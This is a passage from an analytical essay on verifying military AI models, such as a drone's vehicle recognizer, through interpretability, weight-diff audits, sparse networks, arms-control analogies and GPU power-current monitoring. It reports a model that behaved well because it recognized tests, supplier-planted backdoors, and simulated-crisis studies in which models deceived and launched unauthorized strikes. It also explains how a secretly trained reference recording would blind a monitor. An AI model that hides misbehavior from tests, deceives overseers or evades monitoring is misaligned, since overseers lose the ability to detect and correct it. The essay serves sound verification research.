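Nanda's team has since moved further in the same direction. In December 2025 it announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, which it considers far out of reach, in favor of methods it can test on practical tasks. Nanda made the same case for checking research against measurable goals in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that he is a "big convert to probes", which he finds simple and boring but effective. Some readers of the announcement objected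 that important discoveries often come from curiosity, before anyone can say what they will be good for.

Anthropic has used interpretability in a pre-release audit. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misbehavior on the company's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognizing when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted the pattern of activations associated with that recognition, the rate of misbehavior rose to about 8%. Amodei hoped for this kind of use, but it fits Nanda's view better because the researchers were fixing a behavioral test rather than determining from the weights whether the model would misbehave.

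Both men are mainly concerned with advanced models that might deceive people on their own initiative. The drone's recognizer can't do that, but the army still has to consider that the supplier may have hidden something in it, and Nanda's question about missed pieces applies equally to that risk.

### Two more modest goals

An auditor can do useful work without understanding the whole network, for example by auditing only the change between releases. A contract could make this easier by limiting what may change. Suppose the contractor may retrain only the last layers, which hold 500,000 of the network's 50 million weights. Hashes of the individual tensors would prove that the other 99% are unchanged, and the auditor could concentrate on the remaining 1%.

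Allowing only a small set of weights to change between releases would give the contractor less freedom to improve the model, and those weights could still hold a backdoor. The previous release also has to be trustworthy, because the new one inherits its flaws. For the first delivery, the auditor has no earlier release to compare against.

The other option is to build the model so that people can inspect it, for example with the sparse networks that OpenAI has tried on text. This wouldn't depend on an earlier version, but the army would have a less accurate recognizer on every flight. If the sparse recognizer were right on 91% of images instead of 93%, it would make 200 more mistakes in every 10,000, and the amount of protection gained is unknown.

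There may also be a limit to how readable such a network can be. AI Frontiers quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as saying in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, researchers would have solved the problem long ago. Simple rules probably can't identify a tank either. The army should therefore test a model said to be readable by planting faults in it and counting how many its reviewers find.

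If a program already has a release it trusts, auditing changes to that release seems the better choice. A program starting from scratch with a small model has more reason to try a sparse model if it can accept some loss of accuracy. Either approach would require much less from interpretability methods than a full explanation of the network would.

### Do arms inspectors have something that model auditors lack?

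Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that a model gives off no signal like a missile's neutrons, an argument Help Net Security reported. They stress that trained experts can independently check a physical measurement against an objective standard.

The missile example supports only the narrower conclusion that inspection can identify an object. Inspectors could use the neutron detector to distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25 because the two missiles carried different arrangements of warheads. They can identify a model far more precisely with a hash, although the owner must first let them read the file. Inspectors can infer a lot about a missile's range and payload from its type, whereas a hash is only as informative as the tests run on the model it identifies.

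Arms inspectors have often had to rely on indirect measures too. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), agreements between Washington and Moscow concentrated on dismantling missiles and bombers rather than warheads. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the missiles and bombers may be the computing hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers as possible today, though it cites a study that found that the most demanding level of auditing, which includes short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips, is not yet feasible.

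Computers also give off physical signals. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to a GPU's power supply and compared the current with recordings of the work its operator had declared. The method detected hidden training without having seen examples of it, but it needs a trustworthy reference recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector makes the recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training without showing any fault. The current also shows only what kind of work the chip is doing, so training a sound vehicle recognizer would presumably look much the same as training a backdoored one.

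Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power that countries use for military AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to risk in military systems than in general ones, and call for research to test this. A limit on computing power would probably do little about a network as small as the drone's.

They go too far in saying there would be "no way to detect" a model that deceives its supervisors and attacks against orders. The experiments they cite detected such behavior by running language models through simulated crises. One study found escalation in all five models it tested, and another found deception and unauthorized nuclear strikes among twelve newer ones, although passing such a test would prove much less than failing one.

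Their argument is strongest for treaties between rivals, who would be reluctant to share their weights or training data. An army buying a drone from a contractor can demand both, and it can run the drone's network on as many images as it likes. By contrast, Soviet negotiators would almost certainly not have given American inspectors SS-25 missiles to test.
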